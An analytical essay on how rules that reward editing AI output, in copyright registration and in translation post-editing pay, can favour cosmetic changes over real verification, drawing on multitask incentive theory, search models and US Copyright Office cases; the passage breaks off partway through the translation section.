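# Rules that reward editing AI output and their effect on human oversight

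## Editing, reviewing and how a rule can favour one over the other

Edit credit here means any legal, financial or professional benefit a person gets for changing an AI system's output, such as ownership of the result, a payment, or proof that a human took part. Review credit is the same kind of benefit for checking the output, whether or not the check leads to a change. In ordinary work the two overlap, because people who check output find errors and correct them. They do not overlap when the output was already right or when somebody rewords a text without checking it.

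Suppose two reviewers receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from three companies' accounts. One checks every figure against the accounts, finds them all correct and returns the brief unchanged. The other rewords three sentences without opening the accounts. Anyone who later compares the draft with the final versions will find three changes by the second reviewer and no sign that the first did anything. A rule that gives credit for changes would reward the second reviewer, even though only the first checked the figures.

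The example adapts one from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves. In Lijo's version, a careful analyst checks a draft against the filings, finds two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while a colleague reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo argues that these times mean little until someone also counts the errors that got through. The careful analyst at least has two corrections to show for the time, whereas a reviewer whose draft happened to be right has none.

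### What good review consists of

Verification means checking against evidence whether an output is right. A substantive edit corrects an error or changes what the output says or does; any other edit is cosmetic. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people revising AI text towards their own style, records changes from "cozy" to "comfortable" and from "assistance" to "help". Those edits made the text sound more like the participants, as they wanted, but would not make it more accurate.

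Counting changes does not distinguish correcting errors from changing style. The usual count is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, generally divided by the length of the text. Correcting a dose from 50 milligrams to 5 deletes one character, while putting a paragraph into one's own voice may replace half its words. The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a human changes or rejects, similarly does not show whether the overrides were right. If ten recommendations in a hundred are wrong and a reviewer overrides ten, the reviewer may have caught every error, or may have missed them all and overridden ten correct recommendations.

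A better measure has to look at what the AI got right as well as what it got wrong. Oversight quality, in the sense needed here, is the number of AI errors the human catches, set against the number of correct outputs the human spoils and the time the work takes. An error that is still there after the human has finished is an escaped error. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, score checking in much this way, in a design for tests of how well people work with AI. They take the hit rate H, the share of errors corrected, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of true statements wrongly changed, and combine them into the sensitivity measure of signal detection theory:

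d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who corrects 80% of errors and wrongly changes 10% of true statements has a d′ of about 2.1. One who corrects 90% but also changes 80% of true statements has a d′ of about 0.4. The second reviewer catches more errors but is much worse at telling true statements from false ones. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only corrected errors rewards suspicion. They also leave speed out of the score, because a candidate who passes on the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

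*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which is noticing cues that something is wrong, and intervention, which is the power to stop, override or modify what the system does. Rules that reward edits reward intervention, but most of what people want from a reviewer depends on the monitoring that comes before it. A reviewer who monitors the output and finds nothing wrong has no need to intervene.

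The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A careful reviewer easily meets that standard over a thousand drafts, because fewer errors get out. But if the standard is applied to each draft separately, it could count against a reviewer who checked a correct draft and left it unchanged.

### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

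*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is economists' standard account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents' case holds up under ordinary economic assumptions. When a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work, and they shift their attention towards the part that is rewarded.

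How far it moves depends on how the tasks interact. In their model a worker puts effort into each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for a little more. Take one task that the employer can measure and a second that nobody can. The best rate of pay for the measured task then rises and falls with the expression

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder the second task becomes when the worker does more of the first. The employer should pay less for the measured task if the two compete for the same time and attention (C₁₂ is positive), and more if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). When rewording is the measured task and verification is the unmeasured one, B₁ is close to zero. If the two compete,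 the expression becomes negative, and the employer does best to offer no reward for rewording.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case that fits salaried reviewers rather well. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and, within that amount, do not much mind which task they do. A worker on a fixed wage will therefore divide the time as the employer asks. Once one task carries an extra reward, however small, the worker in the model spends all the time on it and none on the unmeasured task. When the unmeasured task is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should pay a fixed wage with no incentive. Real reviewers have consciences, professional reputations and sometimes legal liability, so a reward is unlikely to make them abandon the unmeasured task entirely, but the model suggests that it would shift their effort in that direction.

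*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence of that pull in factories. The researchers offered bonuses for quantity, worth about 40% of base salary, to 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, China. Management could not tell which worker had made a faulty unit, but inspectors hired by the researchers secretly traced each unit to its maker. Output per worker rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The defect rate nearly doubled among workers on a flat hourly wage, while the increase among those already on piece rates was not statistically significant. The journal version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same split.

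Earlier studies had found weak effects or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those studies could usually see quality even when they did not pay for it. They cite an experiment in which a journal paid referees to meet a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. Assembling clocks is very different from reading AI drafts, but the effect in the factories depended on quality being hard to see, and the quality of verification is also very hard to see.

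### Why verification is hard to pay for

An employer might try to avoid the problem by paying for correct results and letting reviewers decide how to get them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this becomes expensive. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches the error with probability q(e). The final output is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Effort affects the result only in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong, so in all other cases a lazy reviewer and a diligent one submit the same correct answer and receive the same pay.

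Yin and colleagues prove that when payments rise linearly with accuracy, keeping effort above any fixed level costs at least a constant divided by p, the AI's error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that minimum rises tenfold. More elaborate formulas, including schemes that verify only a random sample of the work, can slow this growth but cannot stop it. The result generalises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes from their work that a sensible manager may prefer a less reliable AI because its mistakes keep staff alert.

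Workers can check AI output too little even when they don't overtrust it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and experiments with clinicians have tested for it directly. The main model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) leaves this bias out and assumes that workers are rational and judge the AI's reliability correctly. Some still check less than would be best for their employer, because checking takes effort and the institution bears much of the loss from an error. In the model, a slight difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to verify the output and the other to accept everything unchecked.

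Edits appeal to people who write rules largely because they are easy to measure. They stay in the file, and software can count them easily. But as the AI improves, reviewers have fewer opportunities to make honest edits. If one draft in ten is wrong, a reviewer who makes only real corrections can earn edit credit on at most one draft in ten, while a reviewer willing to swap synonyms can earn it on all ten. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, nearly all the available credit is for unnecessary changes.

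### Checking as a search

To say how much harm this could do, one needs some idea of what a minute of checking is worth. Lijo borrows one from the mathematics of search. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces that theory to a US Navy research group which wanted efficient ways of finding hostile submarines in the Second World War. One of its founders, Bernard Koopman, worked out the chance of finding a target when the searcher looks steadily and has no better idea of where it is. Lijo treats an error in a draft as the submarine. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

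1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the mean time it takes to find one. When k is 5 minutes, each minute of checking finds about 18% of the errors that the earlier minutes missed. Returns diminish, but they never reach zero. If a share q of drafts is wrong to begin with, the share still wrong after the check is q × e^(−V/k).

In this hypothetical example, 10% of drafts contain an error, k is 5 minutes, and the reviewer has 12 minutes for each draft.

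| Minutes checking | Minutes rewording | Share of errors found | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 5 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 10% |

Moving five minutes from checking to rewording multiplies the escaped errors by about 2.7. In a thousand drafts, roughly 25 errors escape instead of 9, even though every draft now shows human edits. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the diverted minutes to k, not on how good the AI is. The proportional increase is therefore largest where errors are quick to find, because checking would have achieved the most in those minutes.

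Twelve minutes is also a reasonable time to spend checking. In Lijo's example, a caught error takes 10 minutes to repair and an escaped one takes 600 minutes to undo later. A reviewer who knew that 10% of drafts were wrong and wanted to minimise everyone's total time would check for a little over 12 minutes. The five minutes of rewording would add about nine minutes of later work per draft. But if the reviewer had to spend only 60 of the 600 minutes themselves, they would minimise their own time, according to the formula, by not checking at all. A reward for rewording would then not reduce checking, because the reviewer would already be doing none.

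Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one consequential error, that the reviewer spends all the allotted time on the draft, and that a repaired draft is sound. The last assumption favours the reviewer who rewords, since polishing a correct sentence can introduce an error. The exponential curve is also a simplification. When Lijo tried other curves, the simple rule for how long to check failed, but people who trusted the AI too much still never did better by checking less. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. The 2.5% is therefore not a forecast, but the arithmetic shows that diverting a few minutes can matter a good deal.

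### Two hypotheses about edit credit

The table is based on the assumption that people find no errors during the time they spend rewording. It is not known whether this is true, and there are two rival hypotheses about it.

Under the displacement hypothesis, credit for edits draws time and attention away from verification. People make mostly cosmetic changes to earn the credit, and they miss more errors. This is the case in which Holmstrom and Milgrom's two tasks compete.

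The closer-reading hypothesis holds that editing and checking help each other. A person who has to change a text must read it, and may read it more slowly and with more sense of responsibility than someone who need only click "approve". In the search model, this means that k falls or the total time rises. In the illustration, k would have to drop from 5 minutes to about 2.9 for seven minutes of checking to catch as many errors as twelve. Much less help is needed if the reviewer would not have checked for twelve minutes anyway, and much of the disagreement about edit credit is about what reviewers would do without it. A reviewer who would otherwise skim for three minutes leaves 5.5% of drafts wrong, so a rule that produced seven minutes of checking and five of minor edits would cut the escaped errors by more than half.

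*Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which students had to give written reasons for adopting AI suggestions on their academic writing. The requirement made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some treated it as a formality. This is decent evidence that a compulsory visible act can improve judgement, but giving reasons is closer to recording a review than to editing.

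Results are less consistent for cognitive forcing, which means designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises studies in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also describes a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

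Making people contribute to a text seems to make them feel it is theirs. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with six chatbot designs that demanded more of the user. All six increased the feeling of ownership and most improved recall, but only two helped participants recognise their own wording afterwards. One explanation in the study is that people can contribute an idea without carefully reading what the model then writes. If so, a person's feeling of ownership is poor evidence that they have checked the text.

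The most direct study of editing gives less support to the view that it makes people read more closely. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined beginners revising AI-written audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. One draft told the listener to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected it, though comparing the draft with the video would have exposed the error. In another video, most of those who worked from an AI draft restored an instruction that was conspicuously missing. Some edits introduced new problems. These results suggest that editors fix errors that stand out but miss those they would have to look up. No rule rewarded these editors for making changes, so the study cannot show what effect such a rule would have.

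A fair test would give similar reviewers the same drafts, with errors planted in them, and vary only what earns credit. If rewarding edits displaces review, the group credited for changes should make more cosmetic edits, spend less time with the source documents and miss more errors. If it encourages closer reading, that group should catch more errors, including those that can be found only by checking the source. No such experiment seems to exist, so the evidence has to come from workplaces, where it is easy to confuse a rule's wording, what people do under it and what it causes. Heavy editing, for example, may mean that the rule rewards editing or that the drafts were bad.

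Credit for edits can raise the catch rate without anyone reading more closely, so a higher catch rate alone would not show closer reading. Peh and colleagues give a formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a reviewer changes a statement. If one statement in ten is wrong and all four outcomes (a catch, a miss, a correct statement spoiled, a correct statement left alone) matter equally, the evidence should be nine times as likely to appear with a wrong statement as with a right one. If the reviewer also gets credit for any change, worth as much as one of those outcomes, the required ratio falls to three. The reviewer then makes changes on weaker suspicion, catching more errors and spoiling more correct statements, without getting any better at telling them apart. Evidence for the closer-reading hypothesis would therefore have to show catches rising without a matching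 rise in spoiled statements, and a study that seeds errors but never counts the damage to correct text cannot show that.

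## Copyright: ownership for those who modify AI output

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture or computer program the exclusive right to copy and distribute it. In the United States, nobody holds that right in material an AI system produced on its own, so anyone may copy it. Someone who creatively reworks the material can own the parts they reworked. This is a clear case of edit credit, because a person who changes the output can gain ownership and a person who only checks it cannot.

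### The Copyright Office's rule

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the main statement of the rule. The Office, which registers copyright claims, published it in January after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether anyone can own AI output. It concluded that people may own what they create with the help of AI but not purely AI-generated material. It also found that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. The full list of conclusions, reproduced on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), includes that people can own "creative modifications of the outputs", as well as a creative selection, coordination or arrangement of the material.

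The reasoning rests on an old distinction between ideas, which nobody can own, and the particular words or shapes that express them. *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) reprints an example from the Office's March 2023 guidance, in which a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect something that looks like a poem, mentions copyright and sounds Shakespearean, but the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The Office compares the user to someone who commissions a painting and tells the artist what to paint.

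The Copyright Office takes the same view of a user who keeps revising the prompt, comparing each new attempt to another roll of the dice. Editing differs because the person chooses the new words or shapes directly. Even then, as HHR Art Law notes, the copyright covers only what the human added. If a novelist rewrites the third chapter of an AI-written book, anyone may still copy the other chapters. To register such a book, an applicant must exclude the AI-generated material from the claim, unless the amount is trivial.

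### What a reviewer gets for leaving a text alone

The reviewer who checked every figure in the AI-drafted brief and returned it unchanged would own no copyright in it, because accepting output is not authorship. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Copyright Office's report on a similar case. The Office wrote that however often someone revises a prompt, the final output "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

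The Office's lawyers were blunter a year later in defending the agency against an artist's lawsuit. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they argued that supplying ideas, leaving the creation to a machine and "approving the result is not enough". They relied partly on a 1990 case in which a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and later approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not an author of the drawings.

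The effort of checking AI output does not count toward copyright either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory that hard work alone can earn a copyright. The Office's lawyers also cite a later appeals court ruling that judges should look only at the final product, not the process behind it. An hour spent checking the output against source documents does not affect that product if the reviewer changes nothing.

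A proofreader does not become the author of a text by checking it, whether a novelist or an AI wrote it. Unlike the novelist's manuscript, however, an AI draft has no owner, so a company that wants to own the text its staff produce with AI needs somebody to change it, whether or not it needs correcting.

Even correcting an error may not earn a reviewer copyright. Nobody can own a fact, so a reviewer who replaces a wrong revenue figure with the right one has improved the document without adding anything that copyright protects. The table applies these principles to five reviewers of an AI-drafted report. The last column gives only the likely result, since the Office decides case by case.

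| What the reviewer does | Effect on errors | New copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, finds it right, changes nothing | None needed | None |
| Checks everything and corrects two figures | Removes two | Probably none |
| Swaps a few synonyms without checking | None | Probably none |
| Rewrites every paragraph in a fresh style without checking | Few removed, some perhaps added | Yes, in the new wording |
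| Reorders the material creatively and adds original commentary | Depends on what the reviewer checks | Yes, in the arrangement and commentary |

The second and fourth rows show how poorly the rule tracks the quality of oversight. A complete stylistic rewrite that leaves the substance alone is still a cosmetic edit in the sense used here, however creative it is, but it can create a property right without correcting any wrong figures. The two corrections, which an employer would most want from a reviewer, probably create no property right.

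### How much editing is enough

If the threshold for copyright were low, a few token changes would be worth making. Raising it would lead people to do real creative work or give up on copyright. *Feist* set the threshold at "some minimal degree of creativity", which the U.S. Copyright Office calls a low standard. The Office's examiners do not judge artistic merit and have no reason to ask whether a change made the work more accurate.

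The best-known court case on AI authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, does little to show how much a person must contribute to own a work made with AI. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeal court in Washington agreed that an author must be human. Thaler had credited the machine with everything, so the judges had no human edits to weigh. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The law firm commentary *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) treats it as settled that an AI system cannot be the author, but as still open how far a person can own a work they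 made with one.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made the pictures with Midjourney, a program that generates images from prompts. According to *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, by the law firm Manatt, the U.S. Copyright Office decided in February 2023 to protect the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images. Kashtanova had altered the heroine's lips and mouth in one image, but the Office found the change too minor and too hard to see to count as creative.

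Kashtanova had also used Photoshop to age a face, smooth gradients and modify lines and shapes, according to Mondaq. The Office did not rule out authorship based on such edits, and said in its 2026 brief that it had accepted that edits to individual images "could provide human authorship". The originality test screens out some trivial edits, and a reviewer who changed three words in a report would probably fail it, as Kashtanova did with the lips. But the test depends on how visible and inventive an edit is, so a tiny change to a drug dose would also fail, even though it might prevent an injury.

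Jason Allen's case suggests that fairly modest retouching can qualify for copyright. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen said he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times before he found an image he liked. He then enlarged it with software and used Photoshop to "beautify and adjust various cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts". The US Copyright Office's examiner saw "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering Allen's own contribution if he excluded the Midjourney image from the claim. He refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture, and the Office rejected his application.

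The Copyright Office has not been entirely consistent about whether Allen's retouching was creative enough to register. Its final decision told him that he could apply again and explain why his changes were creative enough. Its lawyers later told the court that he "likely could have successfully registered" the picture if he had excluded the AI-generated material. If they are right, edits that Allen himself described as cosmetic would probably have been enough for registration.

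The certificate would not have been worth much, though, because it would have covered only the retouching and left others free to copy the Midjourney image. This limit on scope probably discourages token edits more than the originality test does. Someone who creatively rewrites 200 words of a 2,000-word AI-written manual owns those 200 words and perhaps a share in the arrangement. To own the wording of the whole manual, they would have to rewrite nearly all of it. Copyright therefore rewards an honest applicant much more for extensive rewriting than for changing a few words to synonyms.

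Rewriting a manual takes far longer than changing a few words, so it could take more time away from checking, though it also requires the person to read the whole text. An employer who values owning the copyright may pay for the extra hours without reducing the time for checking.

Allen sued in September 2024, and his case could change some of this. The law firm McBrayer reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and expected the federal court in Colorado to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. Even if Allen wins, he might not get his certificate. The Office argues that the court could at most send his application back to be reconsidered.

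### Hidden AI authorship

All of this assumes that the examiner knows which parts came from AI. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on applicants' submissions and correspondence. An unedited AI paragraph looks the same as one a person wrote. Unless the applicant mentions the AI, the examiner has no earlier draft to compare with the final text and cannot judge whether the edits were trivial.

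Both leading decisions on edits began with applications that did not mention AI. Kashtanova's application named Kashtanova as the author, and the Office registered the comic on the day it arrived, 15 September 2022. Officials later learned about the use of Midjourney from Kashtanova's social media posts. Allen applied on 21 September, and the Office found out about his use of AI because his prize had made national news. Neither omission was necessarily an attempt to deceive, since the Office did not publish its guidance on AI-generated material until March 2023. The Office is unlikely to discover the same omission in an application for an ordinary user manual, which would not attract that sort of attention.

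The registration procedure has not become much stricter. When Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, reviewed the rule in 2025, it observed that applicants had to give very little information about their use of AI and no documentation. The Copyright Office defends asking only for a brief statement of what the applicant excludes from the claim, rather than a list of tools or a calculation of how much each one produced.

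By January 2026 the Copyright Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier. This count includes only works whose AI use was disclosed by the applicant or discovered by the Office. It shows that applicants can disclose AI use and still register a work, but not how many people did not disclose it or how heavily the successful applicants had edited the output.

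A little arithmetic shows why some might keep quiet. Let V be the value of owning the whole work and s the share of that value that lies in the human edits. An applicant who discloses the AI gets sV. One who conceals it gets V if nobody finds out. Suppose that discovery, which has probability p, cuts the claim back to sV and costs a further L in legal fees and lost business. Concealment then pays, in purely financial terms, when

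(1 − p)(1 − s)V > pL

If the edits account for a tenth of the work's value, and discovery would cost as much as the whole work is worth, concealing the AI's role is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an awkward feature of the rule, which is that people who edit less have more to gain from concealment.

The loss L is real. Kashtanova lost the original registration and received a narrower one. A court can also invalidate a registration if the claimant knowingly gave false information, and the Office's lawyers cite a 2023 decision in which a judge did so because the claimant had not excluded another person's contribution from the claim. Anyone accused of copying a valuable work has a strong reason to check whether AI was used to make it. Manatt therefore advised owners to specify in the application exactly what they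 had created, so that opponents would have less to attack.

The rule probably affects reviewers differently when the AI's role is hidden. Someone who intends to hide it can register the work without editing, so the rule gives them little reason to make cosmetic changes, except perhaps to disguise the text's origin. The pressure to edit falls mainly on people who intend to be truthful or who expect a court or buyer to examine the drafts one day.

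### Editing AI code to own it

Software companies, among others, might expect such an examination. Copyright protects computer programs as written works, and AI now writes a large share of new code. A company that sells or licenses software may have to show what it owns. Manatt's advice, prompted by a comic book, was that people buying works made with AI should find out who authored what before they paid. A company buying a software business has the same reason to ask.

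Guidance for programmers has begun to link editing explicitly to ownership. The Apache Software Foundation is a non-profit whose volunteers maintain widely used open-source programs. An unofficial draft of its guidance, *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, tells contributors that if they curate, edit or substantially modify AI-generated code, their own contribution is protectable. It advises: "Document what you did to make it your own creation." A programmer who followed this advice would keep a record of changes, but the draft does not suggest keeping a similar record of code that the programmer tested and found sound.

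Elsewhere, though, the same draft tells contributors to read AI-generated code, verify that it is correct and be able to explain what it does, because they are responsible for what they submit. They don't have to own the code to contribute it. They may submit purely AI-generated code as long as they follow the foundation's general policy, which covers the AI tool's terms of use and whether the tool has copied somebody else's code. Apache volunteers therefore have to check AI-generated code but don't have to edit it. The draft's advice on copyright and review is reasonable, and it would distort review only if people took the copyright part more seriously than the rest.

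It is harder to say which edits would count for code than for pictures. US law protects the expression in a program but not how it works, and many of the most valuable corrections change only how it works. A programmer may fix a loop that runs once too often by deleting a single character, which is unlikely to create any copyright. Reorganising a large module in an original way might create some, even if the program behaves exactly as before, with the same faulty loop. Renaming a few variables would probably be too slight a change, like the altered lips in *Zarya*.

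Many programmers no longer change AI-written code by hand. They tell the AI system what is wrong, and it rewrites the code. This complicates matters, because a programmer who finds a security flaw and orders a repair has done what a good overseer should do, but has contributed a prompt. The Office's comparison with rolling dice does not fit this very well, because the system revises the existing program instead of starting again. The Office's lawyers acknowledged something similar about images when they told the court that Allen's case did not concern the models released since early 2025, which let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept each image whole or reject it and try again.

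The Office's 2025 report discussed a Midjourney feature that lets a user mark one region of an image and regenerate only that part. The Office thought such tools could give a user control over individual creative elements, and that the results could qualify for copyright in some cases. If the same reasoning applies to code, the code produced by a targeted instruction might qualify too. But the instruction would still have to shape the expression, and "fix the overflow in this function" determines very little about how the new lines will be written.

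Companies can also keep records of what their programmers reject. A log showing that a programmer turned down four suggestions and took the fifth is in some ways better evidence of review than a list of edits, since it records a judgement about code the programmer didn't change. Its legal value is doubtful. Allen rejected hundreds of images, and the U.S. Copyright Office held that choosing a favourite among them did not make him its author. A log of rejections might help a programmer who had combined many pieces of AI-generated code in an original arrangement, because selection and arrangement can count towards authorship, but it would do little for one who had accepted a single complete program. It also wouldn't prove that the programmer had verified the code, since people can reject code because they dislike its style. Authors Alliance pointed out that creators have no clear guidance on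 which records would be most persuasive in a dispute, so a cautious company may keep everything.

It is not known whether engineers edit AI code in order to own it. No study seems to have asked them, or to have compared edits at companies that ask for proof of authorship with edits at companies that do not. The existence of advice to edit for this reason does not show that anyone follows it. Programmers also edit AI code to match house style, fix faults and make it easier to maintain. A change in the amount of editing after January 2025 would prove little, because AI systems also changed a great deal over that period. Better evidence would be a rise in edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged at companies that had just begun to ask for proof of authorship, with no such rise at similar companies that had not.

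There are reasons to expect a weak effect. In the United States an employer normally owns whatever its staff write as part of their jobs, so the programmer who makes the edit does not own the result. Copyright can change the programmer's behaviour only if managers turn the company's interest into an instruction, a target or a form to fill in. Many companies also need copyright less than a novelist does, because they can keep their code secret, run it on their own servers and bind customers by contract. The incentive should be strongest where outsiders can read the code and its owner depends on a licence to control what they do with it.

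### Arguments for a different test

Allen wants the court to accept that a person can become an author by adopting what chance or a machine has produced. His lawyers rely on a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The judges there remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver might adopt the accidental variation and claim copyright in it. He also argues that the law has long protected lucky results, particularly in photography.

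The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the engraver was adopting a slip of his own hand, not somebody else's work. It also disputes that the machine's part was a mere accident. One Midjourney prompt in the case record, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, shades of green and eyes. The Office reasons that if the same words can produce all of these, the person who typed them did not decide what any one of them would look like. Allen's lawyers conceded that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

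For reviewers, adoption is the most interesting alternative because it would remove the need to change a sound text. A company could own an AI-drafted manual once an employee had approved it, and the time otherwise spent rewriting correct paragraphs could go into checking. But an employee who approved the manual unread would secure the same right as one who had tested every instruction in it. Credit for acceptance would be easier to earn than review credit and may be no better for accuracy.

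Photography raises the question of why choosing where to stand should count for more than refining a prompt 624 times. Authors Alliance cites an example from the Office's manual in which ten members of a photography club take pictures of the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. The Office will register all ten pictures, even though some are remarkably similar. Its answer draws on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a portrait. The photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and those choices determined what appeared in the picture. The Office adds that photographers do not own everything in front of the lens, and cites a case in which the copyright did not cover the sitters' pose and clothes or the church behind them.

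Other critics doubt that anyone can separate editing from prompting. *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* welcomed the Office's openness to people who select and rework parts of an image, but objected that doing this through successive instructions is itself prompting. Authors Alliance broadly supports the human authorship requirement and did not want Congress to rewrite the law, but it doubts that courts will easily identify the human contribution when a sentence mixes a person's expression with a machine's. Both criticisms become stronger as AI systems respond more precisely to detailed feedback. If the Office came to accept detailed instructions as authorship, a reviewer could gain ownership without retyping anything, but would still need to have something changed.

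Some commenters wanted the law to protect AI-generated material itself. They argued that this would encourage people to produce more works, which would benefit the public. Others feared that large amounts of AI output would weaken the incentive for humans to create. The U.S. Copyright Office did not find a sufficient case for new protection. In its announcement of the report, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, it said that protecting expression determined by a machine would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright". The Constitution lets Congress grant rights to authors in order to promote progress, and the Office takes authors to mean people.

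Neither side of this debate is much concerned with whether the works are correct, and copyright would do little to make them so, since it protects a false history on the same terms as a novel. A right that rewarded verification would have to protect the labour of establishing facts, which is roughly what the directory publisher wanted in *Feist*. If the publisher had won, it could have barred a rival from copying accurate telephone numbers. Applied to AI output, such a right would let the first person to check a statement stop others from repeating it in the same form. The readers who most needed a verified text would have to pay for it or check the original themselves.

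## Translation: pay that depends on how much of the machine's text was changed

Some translation agencies reward editing with money, as copyright rewards it with ownership. In post-editing, a translator receives a machine translation alongside the original text and corrects it until it is good enough to use. According to Slator, which covers the translation industry, this work went from marginal to central as machine translation improved.

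Some agencies pay for post-editing by the word of the original text, usually at a discount to the rate for translating from scratch, and some pay by the hour. Others measure the edit distance between the machine's draft and the final version after the job is finished, and base the payment on that. A translator who checks a correct sentence and leaves it alone is paid for it under per-word or hourly rates, but earns nothing for it under pure edit-distance pay.

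### Turning edits into money

The usual form of edit distance for translations is the translation edit rate, or TER, which counts the fewest possible changes:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / number of words

A shift moves words to another place in the sentence. When researchers compare the machine's text with a post-editor's own version, they call the measure HTER and divide the number of edits by the number of words in that version.

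Take this 20-word sentence: "Patients who take this medicine should not drive or operate heavy machinery until at least eight hours after each dose." If the machine left out "not", restoring it takes one insertion and scores 1/20, or 0.05. If the draft was right but the post-editor changed "take" to "use", "medicine" to "drug", "operate" to "handle" and "each" to "every", those four substitutions score 4/20, or 0.20.

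The table shows the pay under a simple scheme that would multiply the score by the number of words and by €0.10, which comes to ten cents per edit.

| Machine's draft | What the post-editor does | TER | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Checks it and changes nothing | 0 | €0.00 |
| "Not" is missing | Restores "not" | 0.05 | €0.10 |
| Correct | Swaps four synonyms | 0.20 | €0.40 |
| "Not" is missing | Swaps four synonyms and misses the error | 0.21 | €0.40 |

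The post-editor in the last row left dangerous advice to patients in the text and earns four times as much as the one who corrected it. The Globalization and Localization Association (GALA), an industry body, warns in its *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models* that paying by edit distance alone gives post-editors a conflict of interest. This is an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, because post-editors earn more by editing more, when the aim, in GALA's words, is "to avoid changing what is good enough".

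### Why agencies use it

The agencies have a reasonable case for edit-distance pay. An agency that pays by the word sets its rate before anyone knows how bad the draft will be. If the draft is terrible, the translator has to rewrite most of it for the price of a light correction. Edit-distance pay moves that risk to the agency, which usually chose the translation system and can replace it.

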